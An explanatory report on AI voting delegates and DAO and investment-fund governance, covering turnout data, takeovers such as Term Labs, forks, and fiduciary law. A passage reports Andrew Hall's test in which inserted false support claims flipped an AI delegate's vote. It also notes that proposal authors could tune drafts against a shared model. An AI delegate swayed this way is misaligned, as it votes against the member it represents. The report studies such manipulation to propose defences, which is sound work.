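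AI delegates are least accurate for members with unusual views. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia and Sharma, 2026) tested models against later answers from members of a long-running survey panel. The models matched the group's overall pattern of answers better than they matched individuals' answers. They did best on questions that most people answer alike, and worst on subjective questions and rare answers. In the ten-member pool, the six who want only A would probably have good delegates, while the one who wants only C would probably have the least reliable delegate, even though that member most needs an accurate vote.

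### The delegate that changed its vote

Even a delegate that knows its member well has to read proposals written by people who want them to pass. Andrew Hall, a political scientist, tested such a delegate in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. He and Claude wrote a description of his views on how companies should be run, which he used to instruct the delegate. He then gave it a hard case, a shareholder proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting no, for the same reasons he would have given.

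Hall then added text to the proposal to influence the delegate, including made-up claims about who supported it. The delegate now recommended voting yes, although neither Hall's views nor what the proposal asked Microsoft to do had changed.

Hall also built a delegate to imitate ISS, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote their shares. On 35 real shareholder proposals, it agreed with ISS more than 90% of the time once he had found the right instructions. But small changes to those instructions, such as emphasising "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed the rate. The ISS delegate was harder to sway than one without ISS's principles, though Hall still got it to reverse its position on a Disney proposal by adding a section that presented the idea as mainstream.

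These were informal trials with few proposals, and newer models may resist such tricks better. The sensitivity to instructions is more worrying for a pool because, even without an attacker, whoever writes the standard instructions for members' delegates can shift hundreds of votes with a phrase. JPMorgan was reportedly replacing its outside voting advisers with an AI system, and Hall similarly points out that someone still has to decide which principles the system follows.

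### When many delegates make the same mistake

Delegates' independent mistakes mostly cancel out in a large vote, but mistakes they share add up. Suppose 1,000 members vote on a proposal that 550 of them favour.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| What the members want | 550 | 450 |
| Every delegate has a separate 10% chance of error | about 540 | about 460 |
| One shared flaw turns 10% of the yes votes into no votes | 495 | 505 |

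In the second row, about 100 delegates vote wrongly, but the chance that they reverse the result is far below one in 10,000. In the third row, only 55 vote wrongly, and the proposal fails.

Delegates that run on the same model are likely to share flaws. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) matched people in a German election survey with parties. A language model recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of them, while a model based on experts' ratings recommended it to 20%, and 15% said they had voted for it. Some people may have been reluctant to admit voting for the AfD, but this would not explain the gap between the two models. Among 1,000 delegates, a nine-point gap would mean 90 extra votes for one party.

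Shared flaws also make manipulation more rewarding. The author of a misleading proposal normally has to persuade many people, who will notice different problems with it. If most members use the same model, the author can privately test drafts on that model until it votes for one. Hall expects proposal writers to do this. He also warns that a few dominant AI systems could replace the two firms that now give most of the advice on shareholder votes.

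### Asking, mixing models and confirming

Consulting members is the most direct safeguard. A sensible delegate would ask the member when the expected loss from a wrong vote is greater than the cost of the interruption. Suppose the delegate is 80% sure of its vote and a question takes $5 worth of the member's time. If a wrong vote would cost the member $20, the expected loss is 20% of $20, or $4, and the delegate should vote without asking. If it would cost $500, the expected loss is $100 and the delegate should ask.

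Having the delegate consult its member when unsure works only if it can tell when it might be wrong. A delegate misled by a proposal may be quite sure of its vote and never ask. A vote that changes when someone rewords the proposal is a better warning sign than the delegate's own doubt. Hall recommends telling users when this happens, and suggests instructing delegates to look at what a proposal would do and to discount claims about who supports it. A delegate could also vote several times on a plain summary of the proposal and consult the member if the answers differ.

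However, members may not respond. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, describe Habermolt, a public platform they built in 2026 on which AI agents interview people and look for common ground on their behalf. People can correct what their agent says for them, but getting them to come back proved at least as hard as representing them accurately or combining their views. One approach was to email people the position they were most likely to disagree with. A pool could likewise email members the votes they are most likely to disagree with.

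Interviews can also shape the views they are meant to discover. Low and Duys give the example of a parent who leans towards banning social media for children when asked about mental health, but leans against a ban when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. A delegate should therefore ask its member both questions before recording an answer.

Using several models protects against flaws that only one of them has. If each of three models has an independent 10% chance of misreading a proposal, a majority will misread it only 2.8% of the time, but if all three misread the same proposals, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time. Jia and Sharma found that accuracy depended more on the pattern of people's answers than on the choice of model, so a member with rare views may get a poor delegate whichever model is used. Using several models probably helps more against manipulation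 than against misreading, because a proposal's author would have to find wording that works on all of them.

Requiring members to confirm large decisions limits the damage from any remaining errors. This is easy in a pool of ten, where selling the main asset would need ten replies. In a large DAO, where few members vote even now, many would ignore the request or approve it without reading. Some people would prefer to limit how much delegates can decide. One person who replied to NEAR's roadmap suggested capping the voting power of any AI delegate, as Arbitrum DAO in effect did with Event Horizon.

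A pool also has to decide what happens when a member doesn't reply to a request to confirm a vote. If the delegate votes anyway, the confirmation is only a formality. If it abstains, the member loses their vote, and the pool may miss its quorum. Several Arbitrum voters worried about missing quorum when they cut Event Horizon's voting power, because those tokens had helped the DAO reach its minimum turnout. But automatic votes can meet a quorum without anyone having read the proposal. For large decisions, a pool could therefore count only member-confirmed votes towards the quorum.

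## The record of DAOs: vote data, takeovers and splits

Personal delegates appeal to DAOs because few members vote. DAOs publish almost every vote and payment, so outsiders can check how token-weighted voting has handled real money and disputes.

### How many vote

In the median DAO, recent votes drew an average of 4.3% of all tokens, according to *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026). The mean across DAOs was 9.4%, because a few had much higher turnout. The number of voting addresses was also low, at about 3.2% of the number of registered delegates in the median of 50 DAOs. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an average turnout of 6.3% for DAOs and 70% to 80% for traditional corporations, where large funds routinely vote the shares they manage.

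*Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found a far higher average turnout, 64%, in a group of DAOs on a blockchain called the Internet Computer. But that figure covers only tokens that holders have locked up in order to vote, and holders can set those tokens to follow another voter automatically. If a pool has 1,000 tokens, and holders lock 100 of them and vote with 64, turnout is 64% of locked tokens but 6.4% of all tokens.

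Not voting can be sensible for someone with $50 in a treasury, because the time it takes to read a long proposal may be worth more to them than the money they would lose from a bad decision. Their $50 stays in the pool, where the members who do vote control it.

### Who holds the votes

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) found that the ten largest token holders had more than half the voting power in 39 DAOs, or 81% of those it examined. Delegation concentrated power further, because most delegated votes went to a few well-known delegates.

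Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, traced the votes in five large DAOs up to June 2025. Thirteen delegates held more than half of the delegated voting power at Compound, 16 did at Uniswap, and one did at ENS, which runs a naming system for Ethereum addresses. Messias and Ide partly blame websites that list delegates in order of voting power, so that new members see the most powerful delegates first.

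They also measured how unequally members hold tokens, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one holder has everything. It was above 0.99 at four of the five DAOs. This somewhat overstates inequality among people, since many addresses hold only a trivial amount and one person can own several. It can also mislead because an exchange may hold the tokens of thousands of customers at one address.

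Insiders often have a large say. *Slaying the Dragon* cites an analysis of 872 DAOs. In about 7.5% of them, project owners, developers and other contributors had enough votes, on average, to decide matters alone.

A dispute at the lending DAO Aave in early 2026 shows how concentrated voting power can decide the outcome when members disagree. Aave Labs, the company behind the software, asked for a budget of $51 million. The proposal passed with 52.6% of the votes, on a turnout of less than 8% of the tokens in circulation, so the holders of about 4% of the tokens were enough to pass it. Token-weighted voting allows applicants to vote on their own funding requests. Protos' *Inside DeFi 007* reports that Marc Zeller, who led a delegate group called ACI, blamed three large addresses linked to Labs for overriding the community. ACI announced the next day that it would leave Aave, as a firm of developers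 had already done.

### Whether delegates serve the people behind them

The most favourable evidence comes from MakerDAO, which issues a dollar-linked currency. Fan, Shu and Xie (2025), in *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?*, found that token holders there could tell which delegates acted in their interest and rewarded them with more votes. Delegates with relevant expertise, and with interests closer to the holders', were more likely to vote correctly. Those with potential conflicts of interest tended to vote against the holders. When delegation worked better, the token did better afterwards.

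These results suggest that members can discipline a delegate without reading every proposal, provided they can see how the delegate votes and withdraw the votes they delegated. Calling a vote correct, though, requires assuming that the holders share an interest. That assumption is reasonable if they all want the token to gain value, but it would not help in judging a delegate whose members disagree about what the money is for.

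Uniswap members also seem to consider a delegate's connections and past success. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) studied who receives votes there. According to Messias and Ide's summary of the results, a disproportionate share went to delegates with links to major venture capital firms and to delegates who owned few tokens themselves. Delegates also gained votes after their proposals succeeded.

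Messias and Ide tried to test agreement directly by comparing what people wrote on the forums of 14 DAOs with how delegates behaved. They used language models to extract each person's concerns and sorted people into five groups, including those who cared mainly about the treasury and those who cared about new technology. They concluded that delegates often don't share the priorities of the members who chose them.

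This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The main text doesn't report how often a member and a delegate fell into different groups. The analysis also covers only 391 addresses, all belonging to forum posters whose usernames the researchers could match to a wallet. It doesn't measure what members who never post want, though they are the most likely to hand over their votes and forget about them.

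### Why near-unanimous votes need not mean agreement

DAO votes are rarely close. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) cites earlier counts in which proposals at Compound won 88.6% of the vote on average, and half won at least 97.7%. Readers might take these margins as a sign that members agree about nearly everything.

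Balietti and colleagues examined 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes from 2020 to 2023 on Snapshot, a website where many DAOs vote, to find what the winning options had in common. The table gives the extra share of voting power an option received compared with an otherwise similar one.

| Feature of the option | Extra share of voting power |
|---|---|
| The proposal's author voted for it | 58.8 points |
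| It approves the proposal | 27.1 points |
| It comes first in the list, not second | 7.7 points |

Part of the author's advantage comes from authors voting with their own tokens. In proposals where both the author and others voted, the advantage was 45.6 points with the author's tokens counted and 29.7 without them, so other voters accounted for about two thirds of it.

Some of those voters were probably following the author. Snapshot normally shows votes and the running total as they come in, and authors tend to vote early. The author cast the first vote on 54% of proposals with at least ten voters. A member who sees 95% support on the first day has little reason to study the proposal, and even less to vote against it. The author's advantage was roughly half as large in the biggest financial DAOs, where members have more at stake and so more reason to check for themselves.

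Proposal authors may also have known in advance what others wanted. Many DAOs discuss an idea on a forum before voting, and the author drops or rewrites it if the reaction is bad. Suppose members have ten ideas, of which four have 95% support and six have 50%. If authors put only the first four to a vote, the voting record will show 95% support for every proposal, although support across all ten ideas averaged 68%.

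Some unanimous results are even weaker evidence of agreement because the proposal received only one vote. Roughly a quarter of the options in Balietti and colleagues' main sample came from proposals with fewer than two votes.

The study is observational, so it can't separate members who deferred to the author from members who agreed all along. Either way, an agent that learned its members' wishes from past votes would learn mainly what authors had proposed. This is another reason to discount the DAO-AI agent's high agreement with past outcomes. Balietti and colleagues suggest three easy improvements, all of which an agent running a pool's votes could make: report the author's own votes separately, shuffle the options, and hide the running total until voting closes.

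### The DAO: a flaw in the exit

The first famous DAO, called The DAO, raised about $150 million in ether (ETH) in 2016 to invest in projects chosen by token vote. Its designers knew that a majority might abuse a minority, so they gave members a right to split. A member who disliked a decision could move a proportional share of the ether into a new "child" DAO and, after a waiting period, withdraw it.

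The code for splitting paid a departing member before it recorded that the member had left. If one of the ten members in the earlier $10,000 pool asked for their $1,000, then asked again before the treasurer had crossed out their name, the treasurer would pay them twice. In June 2016 an attacker used a program that repeated the request each time a payment arrived, and took about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of The DAO's pool.

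The waiting period also applied to the attacker, who had to leave the ether in a child DAO for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to argue about what to do. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues, 2026) describes the community's choice between accepting the result, on the principle that the code was the agreement, and rewriting Ethereum's records to return the money to the original contributors. Most people chose to rewrite the records. A minority refused and kept the old records going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

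Ballandies and colleagues compare this kind of split, known as a fork, to moving to another district because of a local policy you dislike. The comparison is good but incomplete, because moving house costs money, whereas anyone who held ether before the fork had the same number of coins on both sides afterwards. Holders didn't have to choose a side at once or persuade the others. A pool of cash or land can't be copied like this. If half the members want to use a plot for a playground and the other half want a car park, copying the group's accounts won't give them a second plot.

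The theft shows a particular risk of exit rights. An exit right is a standing instruction to pay out the pool's money, so a mistake in it can cost more than the bad decisions it guards against. The members got their money back only because people outside The DAO agreed to intervene, which a smaller pool on the same blockchain could not have expected.

### Nouns: a fork that attracted traders

Nouns DAO auctions one digital picture a day and puts the proceeds into a treasury. Each picture is a token that carries one vote. In 2023, when members disagreed about how freely the DAO was spending its money, they adopted a rule that let dissenters fork, or split off into a new DAO. If the holders of 20% of the tokens committed to leaving, everyone else had a week to join them. Those leaving then took a proportional share of the treasury into the new DAO, where they could "ragequit", or withdraw their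 part of the money.

Members used the right almost immediately. In September 2023 the holders of more than half the tokens left, taking about $27 million. Some had lost faith in how the DAO spent its money. Others were traders who had bought tokens for less than each token's share of the treasury, hoping to cash them in.

To illustrate the trade with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 tokens and a treasury of 3,500 ether, or 35 per token, but tokens sell for 28. A trader who buys one and leaves in a fork makes 7 ether. The members who stay still have 35 per token, since each leaver takes only one share. The trader's profit comes from the person who sold for 28 instead of waiting for the fork.

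The fork was fair per token, but it was hard on the remaining members who wanted to fund something large together. If 50 tokens leave, the treasury falls to 1,750 ether, and the DAO can no longer afford a project that costs 2,000.

The low price also showed that buyers expected the DAO to spend its money on things they valued less than cash, since a token with a claim on 35 ether would not otherwise sell for 28. An agent managing such a pool should treat a lasting discount as evidence of discontent, and as more reliable evidence than most votes. It could respond by offering to buy tokens back at slightly less than their share of the treasury, so that unhappy members can leave a few at a time. A pool could also deny the exit right to people who bought after a fork began, but genuine new members would then have no protection in the dispute, when they might need it most.

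The 20% threshold was meant to ensure that members could leave only as a group. It may not have been much of an obstacle, since Messias and Ide found that nine holders together had half of the Nouns tokens by 2025.

### Term Labs: a veto that nobody used

In August 2026 an attacker took about $8.5 million from vaults run by Term Labs, the company behind the lending service Term Finance. The vaults resemble the pools discussed here. People deposited ether or USDC, a digital dollar, and outside managers called curators decided where to lend it. Depositors could check the curators by voting to veto changes to a vault during a seven-day waiting period, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026).

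To vote, a depositor first had to exchange their vault shares for a separate voting token, and almost no one did. According to Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover*, five veto votes between August 2025 and June 2026 received no votes. *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (Anmol, 2026) reports that a proposal needed more than 50% support and 5% participation, and that anyone could make one without holding a minimum stake. The participation requirement offered little protection because the software measured participation against the voting tokens in existence, and there were hardly any.

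The attacker put 0.5 ether, worth about $1,200, into the main ether vault and converted the shares.

| | Total | Attacker's holding | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault shares | 2,838.48 | 0.4852 | 0.017% |
| Voting tokens | 0.5352 | 0.4852 | 90.7% |

For the five USDC vaults, $5 each was enough, because nobody else had any votes there.

This difference explains why the early reports disagreed. Sawinyh (2026), in *Term Finance*, wrote within hours of the theft that the attacker had never needed a majority, and pointed to the 0.017%. Later analyses looked at the voting tokens and found that the attacker, who owned almost none of the money, held almost all of the votes.

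The attacker then made a proposal that copied the wording of the curators' routine notices, including the instruction to "Vote YES to VETO". The first three of its 17 actions switched off the seven-day delay, and the rest called in the vault's loans and sent the money to the attacker. A yes vote counted in favour of carrying out these actions, so a depositor who followed the instruction would have helped the attacker.

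The proposal was public for six days. On 23 August the software executed it, and the delay that should have come next no longer existed. Even a depositor who noticed the proposal on the second day would have struggled to win the vote, because the software counted only the voting tokens that people held when the proposal began, according to BlockSec's *~$10.26M Lost* (2026). One depositor owned nearly all the shares in the ether vault and converted them into voting tokens about an hour and a half after the money had gone. If the depositor had converted them a week earlier, the tokens would have outvoted the attacker thousands of times over. Tokens converted on the second day would not have counted in that vote, so the depositor's only safe course by then would have been to withdraw.

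The Block put the loss at 68% of the money in the vaults. Term Labs closed the vaults, blocked new deposits and wrote down the ether vault's shares by 97%. It later said its lending contracts were sound and that it had restored the fixed-rate loans connected to the vaults, as OneKey's *Term Labs Says Affected Vault Fixed-Rate Lending Positions Have Been Restored* (2026) reports.

A rule that approves proposals unless someone objects fails when nobody is watching, and it fails completely if it also covers changes to the safeguards. BlockSec recommends requiring an absolute minimum number of votes and having a guardian who can cancel a proposal during the delay before it takes effect, because a delay alone only postpones the theft. Sawinyh adds that any change to the delay should wait out the existing delay.

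Hours after the theft, the ether vault's own accounts still listed each share at the old price, because they recorded the stolen money as a loan. A software agent that relied on the reported price would have seen nothing wrong and might have bought more shares.

### When control costs less than the treasury

Term was an extreme case of a common weakness. *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* (White) reports that an attacker spent $20,200 on the tokens of a blockchain that was winding down, and won a vote that gave them control of two applications holding $9.5 million. The attacker took $1.8 million before the operators of Cosmos Hub, a connected network, halted that network for about a day and recovered much of the rest. The Block reports that in March 2026 a proposal backed by about $1,800 of tokens threatened $1.08 million at the lending service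 Moonwell.

As a rough rule, a takeover may be profitable when the treasury holds more than t × V, where t is the usual turnout and V is the market value of all the tokens. Someone who buys tokens worth slightly more than t × V can outvote all the regular voters combined. With $10 million of tokens and the median turnout of 4.3%, control costs about $430,000.

The estimate is crude because buying that many tokens would push up their price, and an obvious attack would bring out members who don't usually vote. It still gives an agent a number to watch, since V can collapse while the treasury keeps its value, as happened at Neutron. An attacker can even borrow the votes, as in 2022, when Beanstalk, another DAO, lost about $182 million to someone who used a loan lasting a single transaction.

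A quorum of 20% would raise the attacker's cost to at least $2 million in this example. It would also block nearly all ordinary business in a DAO where 4.3% of tokens vote.

### Abracadabra: rewriting the quorum

Abracadabra, which issues a digital dollar called Magic Internet Money (MIM), had that problem in 2026. In late September the team running Abracadabra proposed to wind it down and pay MIM holders about four cents on the dollar. The rules required votes from 3 billion SPELL tokens, Abracadabra's own token. Holders cast votes with just over 100 million, and the proposal failed.

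The team tried again in October with the same plan and a quorum of 300 million votes, worth about $26,000, and this time declared that the proposal had passed. Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*, found that only two addresses had voted. One belonged to the proposal's author, who cast 100 million votes, nearly all with tokens bought with money that came mostly from the project's treasury. The other belonged to the treasury, which cast 296 million.

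The team had a case for changing the quorum. Only about 1 billion SPELL tokens still existed, so a quorum of 3 billion could not be reached, and the people who could correct the setting on Snapshot no longer answered messages. The new quorum, 30% of the tokens, was reasonable in itself. Snapshot still shows the proposal as rejected.

The votes that met the turnout requirement are harder to defend, because they included tokens held by the treasury, which is not a member. Without those tokens, turnout would have been about 10%, and the proposal would have failed under the new rule as well.

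Holders of SPELL were deciding what holders of MIM would get, and the MIM holders, who had the most to lose, had no vote. The four cents per MIM came from dividing $900,000 among 22 million MIM. Harrison reports that the treasury address had recently collected another $3 million, which the proposal didn't mention. Including that money would raise the payout to nearly 18 cents per MIM.

An agent should never vote with the pool's own assets or lend them to someone who will. A mandate also needs a way to repair a broken quorum without letting the proposal's supporters choose the new one. It could set the quorum as a share of the tokens that members hold, excluding the treasury's, so that the quorum adjusts automatically as that total changes.

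Term's depositors lost $8.5 million under a rule that counted silence as a yes. Stricter rules can also fail, by blocking a proposal that few voters oppose. In 2026, a group called Ikigai asked the treasury of the Cardano blockchain to return a deposit of 100,000 ADA that the group had lost to a software fault, plus 3,000 ADA for missed earnings. DRepTalk's *Ikigai's ₳103,000 reimbursement goes unpaid for the third time* reports that 129 delegates voted yes and five voted no. Withdrawals need 67% of the delegates' voting power, and this one got 65.2%. Only about 1% of the voting power opposed it, but the remaining third went unused, and the rule counted that as a no.

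### Pools that AI is said to run

Some DAOs advertise an AI agent as their manager. Botto is among the longest-lived of these. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, describes it as a DAO that manages an "autonomous AI artist" whose work has sold for millions of dollars. The agent makes the pictures, but the members vote on which ones to sell.

It is harder to tell whether an AI agent makes the decisions in an investment fund. ai16z, which launched in October 2024 and later became ElizaOS, presented an AI character modelled on the investor Marc Andreessen as its manager. Members were to suggest investments, and the agent would give more weight to people whose earlier tips had done well. This rule rewards being right about facts, much as Critch and Russell's shifting weights do. However, the plan doesn't show who made the decisions, and neither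 does the blockchain. It records what the fund bought and when, but a purchase that software chose looks the same as one that a person chose and signed with the same key.

The token's price doesn't help either. Its market value passed $2 billion in January 2025, then fell by most of that within months, and both changes had more to do with enthusiasm for AI tokens than with the fund's investments. Members who objected could sell their tokens, but selling took no money out of the fund.

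The Arbitrum experiment is better evidence on AI agents with real votes, because both their users and the DAO could restrict them. A fund that wants members to judge its agent would need to publish a log that separates what the agent recommended, what it did on its own and what a person changed.

### Too much voting, or too little protection

Investors in these projects argued in June 2026 about whether DAOs deserve another try. Ali Yahya, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that ten years of experience had shown "direct democracy is a bad idea", though he thinks new founders can improve on it. Jake Brukhman of the investment firm CoinFund replied that governance had turned out to happen almost everywhere except on the blockchain. Simon Hudson, who works on Botto, told Weiss that DAOs are not dead, although many people have had bad experiences with them. Weiss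 remains sceptical, arguing that technology can't fix messy people.

Yahya's diagnosis fits the turnout figures. Most members don't vote, and those who do often follow the proposal's author. If that is the problem, a DAO should elect a few competent people and let them decide. Results from MakerDAO offer some support for this approach.

It fits the disasters less well. Term's depositors had already handed daily decisions to expert curators, and voted only to block those decisions. Aave had professional delegates, but they lost to large holders. A small team ran Abracadabra, and MIM holders might have been safer with more democracy. Representatives would have saved members time in all these pools, but they would not have protected a minority from whoever controlled the most tokens.

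The alternative explanation is that these pools gave outvoted members too little protection. Aave's dissenters could sell their tokens or quit their jobs, but they couldn't take a share of the treasury with them. Nouns gave its dissenters that right, and they turned out to be more than half of the DAO. Those who left got their money and the rest kept their DAO. Even allowing for the traders, that was a better outcome than most of the others.

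This second explanation seems stronger, but Term shows its limit. Depositors there had a veto, a delay and six days to withdraw, but lost most of their money because they didn't act in time.

Brukhman's remark points to what worked at Ethereum and Cosmos Hub, where people outside the voting system noticed the theft and had the power to step in. Most pools can't count on such help, so they should appoint someone in advance who can cancel proposals but not approve them.

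An AI agent could do much of this work, since it can read every proposal at any hour. It should check what a proposal would do before reading the description, because an author can use the description to mislead it, as Hall misled his delegate. At Term, a proposal with a routine title contained an instruction to switch off the delay, and a fairly simple program could have caught the mismatch. The guardian will sometimes be wrong, and if it can block everything, it has the same power as a hold-out under unanimity. Members therefore need a way to overrule it, such as a second vote after another week, with a quorum that counts only people and money really in the pool.

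## Investment funds: legal duties and what members choose when asked

Savers in an investment fund usually have less control than DAO members. Few of them see how the manager votes their shares, and many pension savers can't take their money elsewhere. The law protects them mainly by placing duties on the person or company that manages the money, called a fiduciary. The best-known kind of fiduciary is a trustee, who holds property for other people, called beneficiaries.

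### Loyalty, prudence and impartiality

A trustee's duty of loyalty is to act for the beneficiaries, not for the trustee's own benefit or someone else's cause. The duty of prudence is to show the care and skill of a competent person in the same job. The duty of impartiality is to be fair to different groups of beneficiaries, such as pensioners who want a safe income and young workers who want growth.

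When beneficiaries disagree, the duty of loyalty bars the trustee from deciding by personal taste. Under the duty of prudence, the trustee should investigate disputed facts instead of averaging the beneficiaries' guesses. The duty of impartiality applies to disputes about aims but provides no formula for resolving them. In Edge v Pensions Ombudsman (1999), English trustees had used a surplus to help working members and given nothing to pensioners. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision because trustees may favour one group if they have properly considered the others. Either the sum rule or the maximin rule could probably pass that test if the trustee had reasons for choosing it.

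English judges have mostly treated money as the one aim that beneficiaries share despite their disagreements. In Cowan v Scargill (1985), half the trustees of the mineworkers' pension fund came from the miners' union. They refused to approve an investment plan unless the fund cut back its overseas investments and kept out of industries that competed with coal. Sir Robert Megarry ruled against them, reasoning that a pension trust exists to pay pensions, so its beneficiaries' best interests are normally their best financial interests. Many of the beneficiaries were retired miners and widows who no longer depended on the coal industry.

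Megarry allowed an exception. If all the beneficiaries were adults with strict moral objections to alcohol, for example, a larger pension funded by investments in brewers might not benefit them. The exception does not cover a pool whose members disagree about alcohol.

A written purpose gives trustees more freedom. In Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission (2022), the trustees of two charities with environmental aims wanted to sell every investment that didn't fit the Paris climate agreement, although this would rule out more than half of listed companies. The High Court let them. Charity trustees may exclude investments that they reasonably believe conflict with the charity's purposes, once they have weighed the likely financial cost. The judge warned trustees to be careful about excluding investments on purely moral grounds, because a charity's supporters may legitimately disagree about morals.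 An agent for a divided pool can therefore justify excluding an investment better by citing a purpose in its mandate than by relying on its own reading of what members believe.

ERISA, a 1974 statute, requires managers of American workplace pensions to act solely in the interest of plan members and for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that these benefits are financial. In *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc.* (2025), an employee complained that the airline's retirement plans used investment managers, including BlackRock, who pursued environmental and social goals through shareholder votes. The trial judge found that the airline had breached its duty of loyalty but not its duty of prudence. According to Willkie's *Spence v. American Airlines* (2026), the judge assessed prudence by comparison with other managers, and the airline had followed "the prevailing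 industry standards".

The final judgment, in September 2025, awarded no money because the employees had not proved that the breach caused any losses. It imposed a permanent injunction with new rules on governance and transparency, as Ropes & Gray's *Final Judgment in Spence v. American Airlines* (2025) reports. A single trial court's ruling doesn't bind other American judges, but the court's distinction between prudence and loyalty matters for an AI agent, because a model that learned from how funds usually vote could be prudent by this standard and still be disloyal.

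### Who answers for the software

Software can do much of the work that prudence requires, such as reading every company report and checking the figures. But neither English nor American law treats a program as a person who can hold property or pay damages, so a person or company must be legally responsible for what the program does.

In a speech reported in EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026), Paul Atkins, who chairs the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said that investment advisers remain responsible for their votes even when they use proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how to vote shares. It would be odd if a manager could escape that responsibility by replacing the proxy adviser with a program. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (December 2026)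 also says investment advisers should investigate enough to avoid voting on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. A manager who never checked a model's sources would have trouble meeting that standard.

Loyalty and impartiality are harder to check. The company that built or deployed a model may profit from a particular vote, and a trustee who doesn't know which aggregation rule the model applied can hardly show that the model considered each group fairly. The models in Du's tests usually chose a rule without asking, so a trustee who relied on a model would need to fix the rule in advance and record how the model applied it.

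### Profit or shareholder welfare

The legal preference for money resembles an argument the economist Milton Friedman made in 1970. He wrote that companies should make as much money as they lawfully can, and that shareholders can then spend it on whatever causes they like. This way, members who disagree about causes can still agree on profit.

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued that companies can leave social goals to their shareholders only if shareholders can undo a company's harm as cheaply as the company could avoid it. They gave the example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines for guns. Shareholders worried about mass shootings could spend their dividends on campaigns for gun control, but not selling the magazines would probably be more effective. Since shareholders care about more than money, Hart and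 Zingales concluded that companies should let them vote on such policies.

The main objection predates their paper. In *Voting in Corporate Law* (1983), Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that shareholders can govern a company because they nearly all want profit, whereas voters with very different aims may make inconsistent decisions, as Arrow's theorem implies. Henry Hansmann later added that owners with conflicting interests make slow and costly decisions, which helps explain why most large firms belong to investors, who mainly want a return.

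This objection is strong against asking shareholders to run a whole business by ballot, but much weaker against asking a single question with a few options in a natural order, such as how much of a fund to put into one kind of investment. A Dutch pension fund has asked its members questions like this.

### A binding vote on other people's pensions

Pensioenfonds Detailhandel manages pensions for Dutch shop workers, who have to belong to it and can't choose a different investment plan. In 2018 the fund was pressing companies to pursue three of the United Nations' development goals, and it promised to carry out the result of a member vote on whether to add a fourth, responsible consumption and production. Bauer, Ruof and Smeets designed the vote and studied it in *Get Real!* (2021).

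| | 2018 vote |
|---|---|
| Members invited | 24,776 |
| Members who voted | 1,669 (6.7%) |
| For the fourth goal | 67.9% |
| Against | 10.8% |
| No opinion | 21.2% |

As promised, the fund raised the number of companies it talked to from 394 to 568. It also shifted about €7.5 billion of shares towards companies that scored well on the four goals, a change that 74.4% had supported in a separate, non-binding question.

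Among members who thought the fourth goal would lower returns, 58% still supported it, so expected profit was not the only reason members voted this way.

Because so few people voted, though, the result gives little certainty about everyone else's views. If the 93% who didn't reply had opposed the change by just over four percentage points, the invited group as a whole would have been against it. Bauer and his co-authors point out that voters were older and better paid than the average member, and that such people were less keen on the change, so support may have been higher among non-voters. But age and pay don't measure interest in the subject, and supporters of the Dutch green party made up 14% of the voters who named a party, compared with 9% in the national election. A majority of non-voters may well have agreed with the change, but the size of that majority is unknown.

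### The option that won without a majority

*Investor Democracy* (Bauer, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how the fund went further in 2025. The fund first brought together 49 members for three days of expert briefings and discussion. One of their recommendations was to expand impact investing, which here means lending to unlisted firms for projects with a social or environmental aim. The board then held a binding vote on whether to do so. It emailed about 220,000 members, and 13,619 people took part.

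Of those with an opinion, 47.9% wanted to expand impact investing from 1% of the fund's assets to between 2% and 5%, 38.6% wanted to keep it at 1%, and 15.6% wanted to stop it. (The published figures add up to slightly more than 100%.) The board had promised to follow the most popular answer, so it committed to increasing impact investing by €300 million to €1.2 billion.

Expansion won the most votes but not a majority. Anyone who wanted to stop impact investing would presumably rather keep it at 1% than expand it, so keeping it at 1% would probably have won a vote between those two options. The researchers defend the voting rule partly by citing the economist Duncan Black's result for options that lie along a line, but that result supports the median voter's preferred option, which here was keeping it at 1%.

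A fund's money can be divided, so the agent could also have averaged the answers. In the table, a vote for expansion counts as 3.5%, the middle of the range.

| Rule | Share of the fund in impact investing |
|---|---|
| Most popular answer | 2% to 5% |
| Median answer | 1% |
| Average answer | about 2% |

The researchers' other reasons for their rule are better. The rule is easy to explain and always produces a result. The average would be fairer to the minority, but members could pull it towards their own view by exaggerating. In any case, the board had told members the rule before they voted, so the board was right to follow it.

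### How the question changes the answer

At the end of the three days of discussion, 85% of the members said they wanted more impact investing, but only 52.4% of the same group agreed when they voted on a recommendation to raise it to 10% of the fund. An agent that asked only the vaguer question would have overestimated support for the 10% target. To meet its legal duties, the board then capped the increase at 5% for the wider vote, so members outside the group could not choose the 10% it had proposed.

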